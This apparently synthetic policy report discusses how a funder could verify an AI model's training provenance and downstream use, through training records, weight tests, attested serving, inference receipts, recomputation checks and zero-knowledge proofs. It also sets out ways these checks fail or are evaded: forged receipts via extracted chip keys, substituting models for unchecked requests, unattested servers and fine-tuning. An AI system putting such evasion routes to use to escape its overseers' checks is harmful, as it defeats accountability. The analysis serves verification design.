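A test of descent can settle a dispute only if the award defines which kinds of descent it forbids. "Trained from scratch" could mean that every weight in the system began as a random number, or just that the language model's weights did. The award should list the parts of the system this requirement covers, including any image or sound encoder.

It should also say whether a developer may reuse its own earlier weights, as Upstage did when it copied weights from Solar Open 1 into Solar Open 2. The copied weights can be explained without a foreign model, but showing that the new model is independent now depends partly on the old model's record. A funder that allows such reuse should ask for that record too.

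Text generated by other models needs a separate rule, because a model can pass every weight test and still have gained much of its knowledge from another company's model. Solar Open 1 was trained on 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic data.

When the model is released, the funder could ask Larkfield for the hash of every published file, the settings of any conversion, the name and hash of any imported part, and a commitment to the order of the training data. The funder should also keep the right to run a weight test on any later model that Larkfield sells. If the weights are secret, an expert could run the test at Larkfield's office. Larkfield could hardly object to the computing time, since comparing two models of this size takes very little.

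## What training records cannot show about deployment and use

Tying a model to a training run does not tell a verifier how people use the model. Larkfield promised that neither it nor its customers would use the model for military purposes, but even the best possible training record would not show whether it kept that promise.

### Two developers with the same record

The argument has two premises:

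1. A training record covers events on the cluster up to the moment the weights leave it.
2. Anyone who has the weights can copy them and run them on other machines, which adds nothing to the record.

A training record is the same whether the developer later uses the model only for research, sells it, or puts it to a forbidden use, so a verifier who has only the record cannot tell which of these happened.

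Suppose a second invented company, Denholm, wins the same award as Larkfield. It runs Larkfield's published code on the same data with the same random seed, and both companies use software that makes training exactly repeatable. Every checkpoint then has the same hash in both records, and only the account names and dates differ. Larkfield gives its model to historians who study old planning disputes, while Denholm sells its copy to a defence contractor, which uses it to translate intercepted radio messages.

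Suppose a test uses only the training record and accuses a developer of misuse with probability $p$. Larkfield and Denholm have the same record, so the test wrongly accuses Larkfield with probability $p$ and wrongly clears Denholm with probability $1-p$. The two error rates always add up to 1, which is no better than guessing at random. More detail about the training would not help, because it would also be the same for both companies.

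The operator's logs do cover use on the cluster itself. If Denholm had translated the messages there, the scheduler would have listed the jobs. But the 14-gigabyte model fits on a memory stick and runs on a single GPU, so Denholm has no reason to use the cluster for translation.

### What the record suggests about capability

A training record gives some evidence of what a model might be able to do, because it can establish the number of weights, the amount of computation and the languages in the data. For example, if Larkfield started from random weights and its data contained no Arabic, the exported model will translate Arabic badly.

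This is weak evidence about later use, partly because a model's capabilities can change after export. Larkfield or a customer could fine-tune the model on Arabic in a few days. Compute figures also become less informative over time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that better methods can reduce the compute an activity needs. A compute limit that separated harmless models from worrying ones at the time of the award might not do so three years later.

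A small model can also have harmful uses. *Small models, big threats* (2026), a paper on the dangers of models that need little compute, estimates how much computation several ordinary jobs require. One is transcribing the calls of 20 call-centre workers over an eight-hour day, or 576,000 seconds of audio. An army would need about the same computation to transcribe eight hours of recordings from each of 20 radio channels.

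The funder could test the finished model instead of guessing from its size. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes running such tests inside a trusted execution environment, which signs a statement linking the scores to the hash of the weights. The developer would not have to disclose the weights, but it could run many tests and show only the favourable results, so the funder should choose the test. Imamura's prototype checked short Python programs, not language models. Even a perfect test would give Larkfield and Denholm the same score, because they have the same model.

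### When a copy surfaces

Suppose a journalist obtains a disk from a foreign army's listening post and finds a language model on it. If the hash or a weight comparison links the model to Larkfield's run, the funder knows where it came from. If neither shows a link, that is good evidence that the model did not come from Larkfield's run, unless the army modified it heavily.

A match doesn't show who ran the model or who supplied it. Larkfield had to publish its weights under an open licence, so anyone, including the army, could have downloaded them. The download site may have logged visitors' network addresses, but not why they wanted the model.

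Attribution is easier for a closed model with few customers. Larkfield could change a few unimportant digits in each customer's copy and log which customer received which hash. A copy found unchanged could then be traced to one customer, though somebody might have stolen it from them. The log would be a record of distribution, and Larkfield would have to keep it long after training ended. It would also help only if a copy was found, and an army would have good reason to keep its copy hidden.

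### Servers that attest their weights

A better objection to the argument is that record-keeping could continue after export. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that servers could issue receipts for the answers they produce. These receipts might show that an auditor has already checked the served model, or that safeguards against military use were in place.

Parts of this exist. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models for customers, describes a method that works as follows:

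1. Before the server starts, a tool divides the file containing the weights into blocks of 4 kilobytes and builds a Merkle tree over them.
2. The root hash goes into the start-up settings of a confidential virtual machine. The chip's signed report covers these settings.
3. Whenever the server reads a block of weights, the operating system checks it against the root. If the block does not match, the server gets an error instead of the data.
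4. The customer checks the signed report and compares the root with the published one.

The chip measures the start-up software before the server loads the weights, so the third step is needed for the report to cover data that arrive later. Tinfoil found that the tree added about 0.8% to the file size. Loading the weights took about 80% longer, but they usually load only once, and answers afterwards come at full speed.

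To link such a server to Larkfield's training record, someone has to show that both refer to the same weights. Tinfoil's root covers a packaged disk image, so it differs from an ordinary hash of the checkpoint. If the weights are public, anyone can package them and compare the roots. If they are secret, the public cluster's operator could compute both hashes before export and sign them together.

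Attested serving is much easier than attested training. Larkfield's training run needed 256 GPUs, but one GPU can serve the model, so there is little or no traffic between GPUs to encrypt. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of about 1–3% for well-configured servers, and under 1% on a single GPU. Standard software slowed by 30–40% in some configurations, mainly because each instruction the processor sends to the GPU takes longer in confidential mode. Sending the instructions for a whole step at once removes most of that delay. Cohere, which develops language models, already offers customers a hosted service whose hardware they can check before sending any data.

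A server can also sign a statement about each answer. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, a draft internet standard (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), defines a receipt containing hashes of the weights, the request and the response, along with the time. A sample receipt is 599 bytes, and the hashing and signing take about 37 microseconds. A service giving a million answers a day would produce about 600 megabytes of receipts daily. Tsyrulnikov warns that the hash of the weights proves "byte-level identity, not model correctness, bias, or safety".

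Some services that advertise attestation do not cover the model's weights. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar) describes an audit of one service whose measured claims covered neither the weights nor the software that served them. An administrator might also have been able to log in to the protected environment without the attestation report revealing it.

Physical access is a bigger problem here than on the public cluster, which Larkfield used remotely, because Larkfield may keep its own server in its office. Imamura cites the TEE.fail attack, in which researchers used equipment costing less than a thousand dollars to tap the connection to the memory and extract signing keys from current chips. Larkfield could use such a key to forge receipts. The funder should therefore accept receipts only from a machine that a neutral party, such as a large cloud provider,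 keeps in its own building.

### Checking answers by recomputation

A verifier who has the weights can check a server without special hardware by running the model on the same text. This is faster than producing the answer, because a model generates one token at a time but can process a finished answer all at once. As in training, rounding differs between GPUs, so the check has to allow for small differences.

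*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the server save evidence from inside the model. Every 32 tokens, the server stores the 128 largest values from the last layer, packed into 258 bytes. The verifier recomputes these values and compares them. The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. Honest repeats on different GPUs and with different software gave at most 28 mismatches among the 128, within the limit of 38. When the server added a short hidden instruction to praise tacos, the comparison gave at least 67 mismatches.

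TOPLOC made no errors in tests with four models, three hidden instructions and two number formats. Ong and colleagues say that small changes to the instructions and light fine-tuning are much harder to detect. This gap is serious for a funder because a lightly fine-tuned military version might pass as the original model. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that its method roughly matched TOPLOC on the attacks originally used to test TOPLOC, but improved detection by 48% when the attacker forged the prompt.

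Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, found a way to check the words themselves. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The server adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the verifier knows the random seed, it can add the same numbers and see which token should have won. For each token it computes

$$\delta = (\ell_v + T g_v) - (\ell_s + T g_s),$$

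where $v$ is the verifier's choice and $s$ the server's, $\ell$ is a token's score, $g$ is its random number and $T$ is a setting that controls how varied the answers are. Suppose "permit" scores 2.0 and "licence" 1.8, their random numbers are 0.1 and 0.6, and $T$ is 1. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so an honest server writes "licence". A server that wrote "permit" would get $\delta = 0.3$. Rounding rarely produces a gap that large, and the verifier averages the gaps over many tokens.

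When the server ran the model as claimed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, about a page of text, the test almost perfectly distinguished the full model's answers from those of a copy rounded to four bits. Subtler changes, such as storing some intermediate values with fewer bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The test requires no extra work from the server. In a variant where the server also sends a compressed copy of some internal values, two tokens are enough to detect four-bit rounding.

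Both methods require the weights, and the word test also requires the seed. Without a shared seed, a verifier can ask for answers with $T = 0$, which removes the randomness. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could then use the proper model for these requests and a worse one for all others.

A funder may have to check a service without the provider's help. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for AI services, found only one defence of this kind that a customer can use alone. It compares a sample of the service's answers with a sample from the reference weights. With an average of ten answers per prompt, its median chance of detecting a change to the model was 77.4%. If Larkfield claimed that its website still ran the published model, a funder with an archived checkpoint could test the claim as an ordinary customer.

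#### When the weights are secret

If Larkfield's later model is closed, outsiders cannot recompute its answers, but Larkfield could supply zero-knowledge proofs of them. Such proofs are much closer to practical use for answers than for training. Xia and colleagues list a system that takes just under 15 minutes to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens. The company Attestable reports 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights on one H100.

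*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also covers hidden instructions and hidden reasoning. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds to generate on a GPU, and an ordinary processor can check a proof of that size in about 10 milliseconds. Under the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would make proving take about 6.6 times as much work.

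Song's proof shows that the provider has a valid calculation leading to the answer, but not which machine performed it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) similarly warns that proving a repeat of a calculation is not evidence that the original took place.

### What verified serving leaves out

Suppose Larkfield's public service has attested hardware, a receipt for every answer and a perfect record of recomputation. The funder would know that these answers came from the model trained on the cluster. It could use one receipt and an invoice to prove that Larkfield had sold access to that model, but it could not use receipts to prove that Larkfield had never sold access elsewhere.

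The most obvious omission is other copies of the model. Larkfield could run a second server without attestation, and that server would issue no receipts. Tsyrulnikov's receipts are numbered in sequence, so a gap reveals a missing receipt, but the numbering covers only one server and starts again when that server restarts. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes accounting for all of a company's computing capacity to show what the company has not done. For an open model, this accounting would have to include the computers of everyone who had downloaded it.

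The same weights can also do different jobs with different instructions and tools. A provider usually places hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, before each user's request. One system prompt might tell Larkfield's model to summarise notices for residents, and another to list every military unit and place name in a message. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design whose signed statements cover a fixed system prompt as well as the model, the input and the output, so they would reveal a change of instructions. Tools are harder to cover, because they can bring in new material from outside while the model works. Song explicitly leaves out whether the results of outside tools are true.

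A verifier who can read everything still cannot determine a user's purpose. For example, a user might ask a model to translate "The bridge will be closed to heavy vehicles from six on Thursday". The sentence could come from a council notice or from an intercepted message about tanks, and the weights, instructions, answer and receipt would be the same in both cases.

The verifier may not be able to read users' requests. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* quotes an industry definition of confidential computing as "the protection of data in use", and that data includes users' requests. Customers may have chosen an attested service because nobody else can see what they ask. A funder that requires attested serving could therefore learn more about which model is running but less about what people use it for.

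A customer may also fine-tune the model privately. If the customer's server is attested, its report will contain a new hash, which identifies the new weights but doesn't show how they were produced. An unattested server will produce no report. A model distilled from Larkfield's answers need not contain any of Larkfield's weights, so no server would report a hash linking it to Larkfield. The receipts would show at most that one customer had requested an unusually large number of translations.

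### Testing real access conditions

Training records are much better evidence for some conditions than for others. Suppose Larkfield had trained on Isambard-AI under the University of Bristol's terms.

The rule that users keep to their approved project concerns work on the cluster, so training records are directly relevant to it. A verifier can use job scripts, data hashes and reruns of parts of the training to establish that Larkfield trained a translation model rather than, say, a model for trading shares. To establish that Larkfield's real aim was to translate official documents, the verifier would also need its emails, its plans and testimony from its staff.

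**Commercial use.** The terms forbid commercial use of "the System" (the supercomputer), and users also agree that their research will not be "for private or commercial consumption or gain". Neither clause clearly forbids a company from selling a model years after honest research, so a funder that wants to prevent this should prohibit it in the award. A training record and a weight test can show that the product on sale came from the cluster, but evidence of the sale itself would be in invoices, contracts, price lists and company accounts. A sales contract signed before training began would be strong evidence that the research was commercial from the start.

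**Public release of results.** A training record is almost essential for checking the duty to make results freely available, because without it nobody knows what there was to release. The funder can compare the published file with the recorded final weights and ask about any other finished model in the record. The funder also needs evidence that the public could get the file, such as dated downloads by an outsider and a copy of the licence. The award should define "results", since Larkfield might reasonably think the term excludes a hundred intermediate checkpoints and dozens of failed trials.

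**Security rules.** Several of these concern the cluster and later events at the same time:

| Rule | What the cluster's records can show | What else a verifier would need |
|---|---|---|
| Only staff of organisations named on the grant may have accounts | Which account logged in and ran each job | Staff lists, and evidence of who was at the keyboard |
| Data may travel only to and from approved locations | The addresses and sizes of direct transfers | Evidence of where the files went next |
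| No work above OFFICIAL, the lowest British security classification | The files that a job read, if copies survive | The markings on the original documents |
| Users must obey export controls on their results | When the weights left, and for which address | Export licences, customer lists and the identity of later recipients |

Bristol's terms have no general ban on military use, but an earlier EuroHPC call had one, and so does Larkfield's invented award. Training records can give only indirect evidence of military use, such as data full of military abbreviations. The useful evidence would be sales contracts, public records of defence purchases, the logs of Larkfield's service, and testimony from its staff or customers.

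Service logs have the same weaknesses as an experiment tracker. Larkfield writes them and could leave out a customer it would rather not disclose. To check for omissions, a verifier can compare the number of logged requests with Larkfield's invoices and the GPU time Larkfield rented. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests separate classifiers for cluster jobs and conversation logs. A funder would similarly need a second system to sort the requests by purpose, and permission to read them.

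The military condition also conflicts with the duty to publish. The more widely Larkfield distributes its weights, the less it can know about who uses them, so it cannot honestly promise that no army ever will. A funder could instead require duties that Larkfield can perform and an auditor can check, such as not selling to armed forces or their suppliers, keeping a customer list for a fixed number of years, and reporting any military use it discovers.

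Each of these duties needs a penalty that still works after the project ends. If users break Bristol's terms, the university can suspend their access, stop their programs and close their accounts. These penalties would not affect Larkfield three years later, when it no longer needs the machine. The university can also sue for loss or damage, but it might struggle to show that a foreign army's translations had caused it any loss. An award could instead require Larkfield to repay the value of its GPU-hours if an auditor finds a forbidden sale.
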